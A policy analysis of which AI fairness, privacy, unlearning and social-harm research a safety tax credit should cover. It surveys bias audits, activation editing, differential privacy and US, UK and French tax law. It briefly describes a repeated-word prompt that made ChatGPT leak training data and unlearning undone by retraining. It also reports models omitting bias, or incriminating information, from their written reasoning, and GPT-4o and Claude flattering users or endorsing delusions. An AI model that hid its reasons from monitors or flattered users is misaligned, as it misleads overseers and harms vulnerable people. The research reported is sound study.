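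*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used matched inputs to audit fourteen language models. The researchers took about 6,000 American adverts for entry-level jobs and invented pairs of applicants with the same education, work history, age and gender, but gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to each applicant. Since only the names differed, a consistent gap in the answers had to come from the names.

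OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, treated both applicants alike in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396 pairs, it accepted only the white-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times. That difference of 510 pairs means a white name raised the chance of a callback by 2.12 percentage points. If names had no effect, the 1,396 split decisions would divide about evenly, and a gap this large would almost never occur by chance.

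None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results could be due to chance because the researchers tested so many models. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues think developers' training methods pushed the models past neutrality and are now bringing them back towards it. That is plausible, but only one model from 2023 represents the earlier period in their study.

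Other audits reach different results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 audit of résumé-search software that favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. According to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), most current models score women higher than men, but the wording of the job advert may reverse the effect. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that auditors need several kinds of question to find a model's underlying bias. An audit's results therefore apply only to the model and task tested, and a company that changes either needs a new audit.

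Human reviewers are a weak safeguard against biased AI. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time.

### Why two careful auditors can disagree

The simplest metric is equal selection rates, meaning that a system selects the same share of each group. If a hiring tool selects 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.70. Under a guideline that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is evidence of possible discrimination.

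The guideline is crude. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points would breach it only if the model called back fewer than about 11% of white-named applicants. If it called back 50% of them, the ratio would be about 0.96, and the tool would pass despite a bias that the researchers measured beyond reasonable doubt.

Selection rates also do not reflect whether applicants can do the job. An auditor who cares about that might require error rates to be equal across groups, both for rejecting qualified applicants and for accepting unqualified ones. Another might prefer equal predictive value, under which the selected applicants from each group are equally likely to be qualified.

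These requirements sound compatible, but they conflict when the groups have different base rates, which here means different shares of qualified applicants. In this invented example, a tool with equal error rates assesses 100 people from each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 8 of 40 (20%) | 14 of 70 (20%) |
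| Total selected | 56 | 38 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 86% | 63% |

An employer who hires from group B will more often hire someone unqualified. To equalise the predictive value without rejecting more qualified people, the developer could make the tool stricter with group B's unqualified applicants, so that it selects 4 of them instead of 14. Then 24 of the 28 people selected from group B would be qualified, or 86%, the same as in group A. But an unqualified applicant from group A would now have a 20% chance of selection, compared with about 6% for one from group B, so the error rates would no longer be equal.

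The conflict follows from a formula:

*odds that a selected applicant is qualified = odds that any applicant in the group is qualified × (share of qualified applicants selected ÷ share of unqualified applicants selected)*

With equal error rates, the bracketed ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4, for both groups. The odds of being qualified before selection are 60 to 40 in group A and 30 to 70 in group B, and multiplying both by the same number leaves them unequal. The only useful exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person.

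A well-known dispute had this structure. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black people high-risk almost twice as often as white people. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both sides had their figures broadly right. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that no imperfect program can meet both standards of fairness when the groups reoffend at different rates.

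If the law required the work to reduce discrimination, the IRS would need to choose a metric, because a change can reduce one measure of discrimination while increasing another. It would not need to choose one if the law simply covered fairness research. ARI's memo refers to reducing discriminatory outcomes. Haykel's version aims for "all users" to enjoy "comparable benefits", which is no more precise and leaves out some of the people most at risk. For example, the user of a hiring tool is the employer, and the rejected applicant may never have used it.

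### A hiring study that uses alignment methods

A common remedy for biased hiring models is to instruct them not to discriminate, and early tests suggested that this worked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested it under conditions closer to real hiring. They gave language models real résumés from the information technology sector, varied the names to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

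With a simple prompt, the gaps between groups almost disappeared. The researchers then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name and location, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps returned and reached 12 percentage points. For example, the gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from 2 to 11 points when the prompt described Meta. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference.

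Reading the models' reasoning did not expose the problem. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés changed when researchers altered only the candidate's apparent race or gender. Neither appeared as a factor in the model's written reasoning.

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the bias from inside the models. As a language model reads, it turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Many concepts seem to correspond to particular directions in the space that these numbers define. The edit uses this fact:

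1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white candidates, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the result. This gives a direction, *u*, that tracks race.
3. Find the point *b* on that direction halfway between the two groups.
4. Whenever the model reads a résumé, move its activations to *b* along that direction and leave the rest alone.

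For an activation *v*, and a direction *u* of length 1, the edited activation is:

*v′ = v − (v·u − b)u*

If white candidates average 5 along the race direction and Black candidates average 1, the edit sets every candidate to 3, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell them apart.

The edit usually reduced the gaps in four open models to less than 1 percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when résumés had no names but mentioned a college that suggested the candidate's race, such as Howard, a historically Black university. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for a small version of Google's Gemma 3. Only someone with access to a model's internals can make such an edit, so an employer that rents a closed model would have to rely on the developer to make it. The study also left out detailed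 job descriptions, which real recruiters would normally provide.

The technique came from research on why models refuse harmful requests, and other researchers have used similar methods to make models more truthful. Marks works at Anthropic, and Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much work on catastrophic AI risk. A narrow credit that covered interpretability methods could have paid for this study even if its rules didn't mention fairness.

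*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) extended this work by automating the search for hidden biases. Karvonen and Marks had decided in advance to look for race and gender. In the newer method, a language model reads a small sample of applications and suggests attributes that might influence decisions. Software then produces two versions of each application, one emphasising the attribute and one removing it, and compares the tested model's decisions. The method reports a hidden bias if the difference is statistically significant and the tested model cites the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

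Arcuschin and colleagues tried this on seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions. For hiring they reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés and again found preferences for women and Black candidates, mostly of 3 to 5 percentage points. They also found some biases that the earlier study had not looked for, including one model's preference for Spanish speakers. In the lending test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. Many possible biases did not qualify as hidden because the models mentioned the attribute, though the researchers counted as a mention even a remark that the attribute was irrelevant.

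Unreliable reasoning is also a problem for catastrophic-risk research, because developers read models' reasoning to catch dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. A method for finding what a model omits from its account of a loan decision might help. It would need adapting, because an auditor can add or remove an applicant's religion with one sentence but has no equally simple way to add or remove a model's hidden aim.

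### Tests for political bias

Bias research now includes political bias as well as discrimination. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

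OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than their predecessors. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias, but that share is low partly because people seldom ask it about politics.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced a test based on matched inputs, much like a hiring audit. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests that approach an issue from opposing political sides. The main score measures whether a model helps both sides equally well. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, two Anthropic models scored 95% and 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1,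 published in September, reports a score of 98.3% for that model without special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

These scores depend on the grader as well as the model. Anthropic used Claude as its main grader and checked the results with GPT-5, which agreed about even-handedness in 92% of cases. In a similar exercise, human graders agreed 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two AI graders differed most over Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

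Both companies did this work without a tax credit, and had good reasons to. People of all political views buy their products, and Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies had to adapt to the Trump administration's procurement rules and to the commercial risk of complaints about bias. A credit would probably reward some tests of this kind that companies would have run anyway.

### Differential privacy

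Privacy research has a mathematical definition that most of its researchers accept as a standard, and fairness research does not. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced this definition, called differential privacy, in 2006. It requires that the result of an analysis be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data is included.

Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except for one person's record. A procedure *M* that involves some randomness is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*:

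*Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]*

The number epsilon (ε) limits how much one person's data can affect the result. At an epsilon of zero, no one's data affects the result, so privacy is perfect but the analysis is useless. At 0.1, including someone's record can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. The limit rises to about 2.7 times at an epsilon of 1 and about 22,000 times at 10, which is almost no guarantee.

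An old survey technique shows how randomness protects privacy. A researcher asks a group whether they have ever cheated on their taxes, and each person secretly flips a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A cheat will say yes 75% of the time and an honest taxpayer 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and epsilon is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. A yes is only weak evidence about any individual, but the researcher can still estimate the total. If 35% of people say yes, about 20% have cheated.

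To train an AI model with differential privacy, engineers limit how far any single example can change the model at each step and then add random noise. Martín Abadi and colleagues set out the method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). The noise makes the model less capable. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters and an epsilon of 2, and said it performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma's guarantee applies to individual passages of training text, so someone who appears in hundreds of passages has much weaker protection.

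### Extracting data from a trained model

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that language models can memorise parts of their training data. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text, then checked 1,800 passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Of these, 604 were copies of training data, and some of these copies contained people's names and contact details.

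Later safety training did not solve the problem. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Carlini and others found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it stop repeating the word and output training text instead. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. Developers also try to keep personal data out of the training data. OpenAI, for instance, filtered GPT-6 Astra's training data to reduce the personal information in it.

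Extraction research is useful beyond privacy because it tests whether a model contains information it does not normally reveal. People who worry about biological weapons, for example, want to know whether a model contains instructions for making a pathogen.

### Unlearning personal data and dangerous knowledge

European law gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data in many circumstances. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but it can't delete a document from a trained model the same way, because the document's effects are spread across billions of numbers. The reliable solution is to retrain the model without the document, which can be extremely expensive. Research on machine unlearning looks for cheaper ways to remove those effects.

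*Machine Unlearning*, by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), describes an early approach that divides the training data into parts, trains a separate small model on each, and combines their predictions. If someone asks for their data to be deleted, the company retrains only the model that was trained on it. With 20 parts, this takes roughly a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all. But a leading language model is a single huge system, so researchers generally have to alter the finished model to make it forget something.

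Safety researchers adopted unlearning because users can't trick a model into explaining how to make a weapon if it lacks that knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Nathaniel Li and colleagues assembled 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test for knowledge useful in biological, chemical or cyber attacks. They also published an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations when it processes hazardous text and keeps them stable when it processes ordinary text. One model's score on the biology questions fell from 64% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while its score on general knowledge fell by only one point.

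Later in 2024, Jakub Łucki and colleagues reported that they could restore most of the dangerous ability by training the altered model on ten unrelated examples. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested several unlearning methods by retraining models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts, then asking about others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach without removing it. This is a serious problem for anyone planning to publish a model's weights, since anyone who downloads the model can retrain it. It is also a problem for privacy, because someone who asks for their data to be erased presumably doesn't want it to remain recoverable.

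Keeping the knowledge out from the start seems to work better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than earlier defences withstood, and showed no loss of other abilities. They could still use dangerous information included in a prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who already had the right documents.

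Leading companies still rely heavily on safeguards outside the model itself. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5.1, its public model in September 2026, has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for vetted users. Fable's extra safeguards block dangerous requests about biology, but the model still contains the knowledge needed to answer them. A reliable way to remove that knowledge would therefore be valuable, and current practice suggests that companies do not have one.

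### What the law already makes companies do

AI systems that discriminate or leak personal data harm people who have no say in how companies build them, but the companies already bear some of the cost. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the EU's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. Privacy law also exposes companies to fines and can require them to delete data. Legal liability would be a much weaker deterrent against an AI-assisted pandemic, because no company could compensate all the victims.

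Legal pressure has gaps, though. Rejected applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down, and Karvonen and Marks found biases that a simple audit would miss. The law can also discourage research, because a company that discovers discrimination in its own product creates evidence for people who might sue it. ARI's plan could make this worse, since a company would have to publish its findings to claim the credit. A 25% credit on a $400,000 study is $100,000, which is little compensation for giving plaintiffs the main evidence in a class action. A credit meant to encourage thorough fairness research would probably need some legal protection for companies that report and fix what they find.

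Anthropic already tests its models for demographic bias before release without a tax credit, using a standard set of questions that can elicit stereotyped answers. One question describes an old person and a young person at a book club and asks which was forgetful, without giving enough information to tell. Mythos 5.1 correctly avoided guessing on 100% of such questions. Paying Anthropic to repeat this test would achieve nothing, but the perfect score may be a reason to pay for a harder one.

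Developers can also profit from fairness. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) concludes that a well-designed hiring model can be both accurate and fair. To the extent that this is true, employers will pay for fairness as part of a better product. Similarly, developers must protect patients' data to win contracts with hospitals.

The methods differ widely in their value against catastrophic risk. Editing activations, searching for hidden biases and testing whether a model has really forgotten something can all help, but calculating selection rates can't. Differential privacy, though mathematically rigorous, is less useful here because it limits what a model learns from any one record, and knowledge about weapons tends to appear in many documents. It would do little to keep such knowledge out unless the noise it adds during training also ruined the rest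 of the model.

For a tax official, the practical distinction is between routine work and the development of new methods:

| Routine work | Development of a new method |
|---|---|
| Calculating a hiring tool's selection rates each year | Finding biases that nobody thought to test for |
| Running a standard bias test before each release | Removing a bias so that it does not return when the prompt changes |
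| Deleting a customer's records on request | Making a model forget something that retraining cannot restore |
| Adding noise to usage statistics with existing software | Training a large model with a low epsilon and little loss of ability |

A company that spends $200,000 on the audit New York requires would receive $50,000 from a 25% credit for work it had to do anyway. The case for subsidizing the projects on the right is much stronger, because their results are uncertain and other companies could copy them. American law already excludes routine quality-control testing from the general research credit, and a safety credit could use the same exclusion.

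Some work would still move from one category to the other. Anthropic's staff were doing research when they designed the paired political prompts, but running the finished test on each new model is closer to quality control. The same employees may do both in the same month, so the company would have to record the hours for each separately.

The credit's effect also depends on who can claim it. Haykel describes ARI's credit as one for developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. A specialist firm that makes hiring software would get nothing for making that software fairer, even though it determines who gets an interview. Including fairness in the scope clause would do little for many of the systems that most worry fairness researchers, unless Congress also made more companies eligible.

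## Governance research and studies of social harm

Much fairness and privacy research consists of writing and testing software, so it can already qualify for the general American research credit. Studies of how chatbots affect lonely people, or of who should have the power to stop a dangerous release, depend more on surveys, interviews and legal analysis. Congress has excluded social science from the credit since creating it in 1981, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022). A safety credit that used the same definition of research would exclude most of these studies.

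### The social-science exclusion in American law

Section 41(d)(4)(G) of the Internal Revenue Code, in *Credit for increasing research activities*, excludes "any research in the social sciences, arts, or humanities" from the credit. Treasury rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, under *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, add that social science includes economics, business management and the behavioural sciences.

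The rules give the example of an insurance company developing a new life insurance policy. The company studies how price and tax treatment will affect demand, how much interest rates may vary, and how many customers are likely to die, using published data and its own past claims. The Treasury classes all of this as social science, so the company gets no credit for it. Forecasting deaths takes a lot of mathematics, which suggests that a large dataset or difficult statistics would not qualify an AI company's study of chatbots and employment for the credit.

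Inspectors are supposed to judge research by its methods and ignore its purpose. The IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) explains that a company developing a new formula for artists' paint can claim the credit, even though the paint benefits the arts, but that research into Van Gogh's life does not qualify. By the same reasoning, a developer could claim the credit for building software that detects suicidal thinking in a chat, but not for interviewing the people who wrote the messages.

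Repealing the exclusion would not be enough, because section 41 has other requirements that studies of social harm tend to fail:

- The research must rely on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.
- The company must intend to use the results in a new or improved product, process or piece of software.
- The work must take place before the product is ready for sale.
- Routine data collection, market research and work on management techniques do not count.

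A study of people who use a chatbot already on sale could fail all four. The developer might get around the third by tying the study to its next model, since the rules treat an improved version as a new project. Drug companies are explicitly exempt from that requirement when they claim for further clinical tests of a drug already on the market, but only if the tests are for new uses of the drug or something similar, such as a new dosage. Research on what a chatbot does to its existing users is more like monitoring a drug's side effects, which the exemption does not mention.

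A company gains little by combining social science with engineering. If at least 80% of the research on a product is technical experimentation, the rest can qualify too, unless it is an excluded type, such as social science. Paying a university to do the social science doesn't help either, because the separate credit for basic research at universities also excludes it.

### How Britain and France treat the same work

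Britain excludes social science from R&D tax relief through its definition of science. The government's guidelines, reproduced in *R&D tax relief* (2023) by HMRC, the British tax authority, define science as the study of "the physical and material universe". Paragraph 15A excludes the arts, humanities and social sciences, including economics. In April 2023 the government widened the definition to include advances in pure mathematics but kept this exclusion.

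A social scientist's salary may still qualify. Under HMRC's *R&D tax relief* manual, eligibility depends on the nature of the work, whatever the person's job title or professional background. One of its examples is a film studio that builds software to preview costumes on digital actors. The studio can claim for working out how to make layered cloth move realistically, but not for designing the clothes. By analogy, a company could probably claim for a psychologist who helped engineers detect emotional dependence in text, but not for one who surveyed users about their friendships. HMRC warns that the burden of proof grows as a project gets closer to the boundary of what qualifies.

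Social science can qualify for France's research tax credit. The tax authority's guidance, *Définition des activités de recherche et développement éligibles* (Bulletin Officiel des Finances Publiques, 2021), uses the definition of research in the Frascati Manual, an international standard for research statistics. That definition includes work that adds to knowledge of humanity, culture and society. To qualify, a project must be new, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible.

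The French examples are nearly the reverse of the American one. Developing new theories of risk counts as basic research. Studying new types of insurance contract to cover new market risks counts as applied research, and devising a new way to manage an investment fund can count as experimental development. A French developer might therefore claim the credit for a well-designed study of chatbots and loneliness. However, an inspector could object that the decree behind the guidance describes basic research in terms of physical and natural phenomena.

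In France, the Ministry of Higher Education and Research's scientific experts assess the research that companies claim for, according to the ministry's *Guide du crédit d'impôt recherche* (2025), which has a section on archaeology. A company can also ask for a ruling on its project in advance. The IRS would need something similar to judge studies of social harm.

Admitting social science does not seem to have overwhelmed the French credit. The same ministry reports in *Le crédit d'impôt recherche en 2019* (2022) that banks and insurers accounted for 1.7% of the €24.1 billion that companies declared, or roughly €410 million. This is a rough indication, because the figures are by industry rather than discipline. Banks also develop software, and companies in other industries may employ social scientists.

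Even this small share has attracted opposition. *Amendement n°I-CF19* (Pouzyreff, Brosse and colleagues, 2025) proposed barring financial and insurance companies from the credit so that more of the money would go to high-technology research, but the amendment failed.

Congress could follow the French approach in an American safety credit, but it would have to do so explicitly. To cover studies of social harm, the law would need its own definition of research, or a statement that four of section 41's rules do not apply: the social-science exclusion, the requirement to rely on natural science or engineering, the link to a new product, and the exclusion of research done after a product is ready for sale. The law should keep the exclusion for routine data collection, such as counting a company's monthly users, because that is not research. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes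 its credit as a complement to existing research incentives. If Congress added the credit to section 41 without other changes, that section's definition of research would exclude much of the governance work on ARI's list.

### What companies study

Anthropic regularly measures how people use its models for work. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), Kunal Handa and colleagues used AI to match more than four million conversations with Claude to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. Software development and writing accounted for nearly half of the use. In about 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the job's tasks. The researchers judged that Claude was helping a person with the task in 57% of cases and doing it for them in the other 43%. Because these figures only describe what people ask Claude to do, they cannot show whether anyone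 lost a job as a result.

OpenAI has studied emotional reliance with the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Voice at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence more than text did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

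The most widely reported result was that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this result can't show that heavy use causes loneliness, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. A companion study analysed more than three million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. It found that a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

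OpenAI published its first estimates of delusions and self-harm among ChatGPT users in October 2025, two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. It estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

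Rare conditions are hard to count, as OpenAI acknowledged. Suppose 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or 9,993 people. About 93% of its alarms will then be false. Someone has to check a sample by hand, and even clinicians in OpenAI's exercise agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response from the model was acceptable.

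Anthropic has looked for milder forms of the same problem. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the model might be distorting someone's view of reality, replacing their values with its own judgements, or leading them to act against their values. They rated the potential for distorted beliefs as severe in about one conversation in 1,300. In some of these, Claude enthusiastically agreed with people who believed that others were persecuting them. Users tended to rate conversations higher when this potential was greater. The researchers could see only the conversations, so they measured the potential for harm and seldom learned what people did afterwards.

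### Which parts are computer science

Each of these projects combines computer science with social science, and an American inspector would have to separate the two.

| Project | Mainly computer science | Mainly social science |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on work | Sorting private conversations without having staff read them | Drawing conclusions about jobs from the tasks |
| OpenAI and MIT on emotional reliance | Building software that detects emotional cues | The user survey and the four-week experiment |
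| OpenAI on psychosis and self-harm | Training the model to respond better | Deciding what counts as a sign of illness and what a good response would be |
| Anthropic on distorted beliefs | Running the classifier on 1.5 million conversations | Defining distortion and finding out whether it harmed anyone |

Under present law, a company might receive a credit for software that detects emotional cues, but probably not for the experiment that tests whether those cues are related to loneliness, because the experiment would count as behavioural science. The credit would therefore favour collecting statistics about conversations over finding out what they indicate about users' wellbeing.

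The exclusion could also affect a credit limited to catastrophic-risk research. Companies test whether a model helps people plan a biological attack by giving some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then comparing their plans. In the test Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, volunteers with the model scored about two and a half times as high as those without it. The volunteers wrote about biology, but the experiment measured human performance, which a strict inspector could call behavioural science. Research on manipulation has the same difficulty, because the direct way to measure persuasion is to see whether people change their minds. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites an internal analysis, completed after the launch of GPT-4o, which found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standard for harmful persuasion. Even a credit limited to catastrophic risks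 would need an exception for experiments with human volunteers.

### Governance research and the lobbying rule

Governance research raises a different problem, because much of it is about rules that will apply to the company paying for it. It includes at least four kinds of work:

- **Technical tools for governance**, such as a way to verify that a data centre is not training a prohibited model.
- **Risk-management frameworks**, which set out the tests a model must pass before release and who can stop it.
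- **Audit standards**, which outside inspectors could use to check a company's claims.
- **Policy papers** about what governments should do.

Building technical governance tools is engineering and could qualify under either a narrow or a broad credit. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) lists many projects of this kind. There is also a good case for subsidising them, since a developer gains little from a device that lets other people inspect its data centres.

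The case for crediting a company's own risk-management framework is much weaker. In an example in the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer's staff and consultants interview employees, study other companies and recommend a new organisational structure. The Treasury treats this as management work, which does not qualify for the research credit. A team that decides which executive may halt the release of a model is doing something similar. California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, so they would have to write one even without a credit. ARI's plan would also be circular if writing the required Responsible Scaling Policy counted as governance research, because a company could then claim part of the cost of becoming eligible.

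Policy papers are the hardest kind of research to subsidise safely because they can be indistinguishable from lobbying. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI sent the White House proposals for national AI policy that included relief from state AI laws and protection for training models on copyrighted material. Both would have helped OpenAI, but the document also contained arguments about national security and economic growth that a neutral scholar might have made.

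Section 162(e) of the American tax code already bars companies from deducting what they spend on influencing legislation, taking part in election campaigns, or persuading the public to support or oppose a bill. It also covers direct attempts to influence the official positions of the president, cabinet members and certain other senior officials. Congress extended the rule to "research for, or preparation, planning, or coordination of" any of these activities, because a company could otherwise deduct the cost of the study behind a lobbying campaign and lose only the deduction for the meetings.

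To decide whether a piece of research served lobbying, the Treasury's rules look at the circumstances:

- how close in time the research was to the lobbying
- whether the two dealt with similar subjects
- whether the lobbyists asked for the research
- whether the company also used it for something else
- whether a specific bill existed when the work began

If the research had two purposes, the company must divide the cost reasonably between them.

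Section 162(e) denies a deduction and does not mention credits. If a company spends $1 million on a paper arguing that Congress should override state AI laws, it cannot deduct the expense because the paper supports lobbying. Deducting an ordinary business expense of the same size would save it $210,000 in tax. A 25% credit for governance research would pay the company $250,000 for the paper unless the law excluded it. Lobbying expenses would then receive a larger tax benefit than ordinary business expenses, even though Congress deliberately denied them the deduction.

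Applying section 162(e) to the credit would fix the clearest cases, but the section mainly covers attempts to influence legislation and a small group of senior officials. It generally does not cover comments to a regulator's staff or a seat on a committee that writes technical standards. An AI developer could therefore use the credit to fund a study recommending an audit standard that its models already meet and its smaller rivals can't afford. Even if the study were sound, the public would be paying one competitor to influence the rules for all of them, which is the kind of influence that Yew and Judge warned about.

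A broad credit could avoid most of this danger by covering technical governance tools but not frameworks, standards advocacy or policy papers. That would exclude some useful scholarship, but universities and policy institutes produce plenty of it without access to confidential company information.

### The case for paying companies to study harm

Studies of social harm have a better claim to the credit than policy papers because technical researchers need to know what is going wrong. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the model sometimes endorsed users' delusions and harmful plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's own account, reports that routine tests had looked good and users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers felt that something was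 slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches specifically measured flattery.

Sharma and colleagues' result suggests that this was more than bad luck. If people give higher ratings to conversations that may distort their beliefs, a developer that trains its model to earn high ratings could make the problem worse while its measurements improve. Engineers would not discover this by studying the model alone. Measuring harm can also change what engineers test. After OpenAI counted conversations that showed emotional dependence, it added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models.

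Companies also have evidence that no one else can collect. An outside researcher can recruit a thousand volunteers, but only OpenAI can search the conversations of hundreds of millions of people for a problem that affects seven users in ten thousand. Other developers, doctors and regulators can then use the results for free, which is the usual economic reason for a subsidy.

The weakness of this case is that money may not be what stops companies from doing these studies. An experiment on a thousand people costs very little compared with training a model, and, as with fairness research, a credit is little compensation for producing evidence that could help people sue the company. For example, according to court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, a study that Facebook's owner, Meta, began in 2020 found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious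 and lonely. Meta ended the project without publishing the result. A company spokesman said the study's method was flawed.

ARI's requirement to publish findings would only partly help. A company that expected unfavorable findings could forgo the credit for that study, or choose a question less likely to produce them. The credit would then pay mostly for research that companies were comfortable publishing.

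### Grants to independent researchers

The government could instead give the money to researchers who don't work for AI companies. The Congressional Research Service counts grants among the main ways the federal government already supports research. The British government's AI Safety Institute took this approach in October 2024, when it offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting society from AI's risks, including deepfakes and failures in finance and health care.

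A credit may not buy more research than a grant of the same size. The Service reports that from the 1980s to the early 1990s, each dollar of the American research credit led, on average, to about one dollar of additional research. If that held for studies of social harm, $25 million of credits would produce about $25 million of extra research, as would $25 million of grants, ignoring administrative costs. The estimate is old and covers research of every kind, but if it is roughly right, the choice between credits and grants depends mostly on who should choose the questions and report the answers.

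The best evidence on whether company funding influences research findings comes from medicine. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, found that drug and device studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. AI companies may behave better or worse than drug companies, but they have a similar interest in favourable findings.

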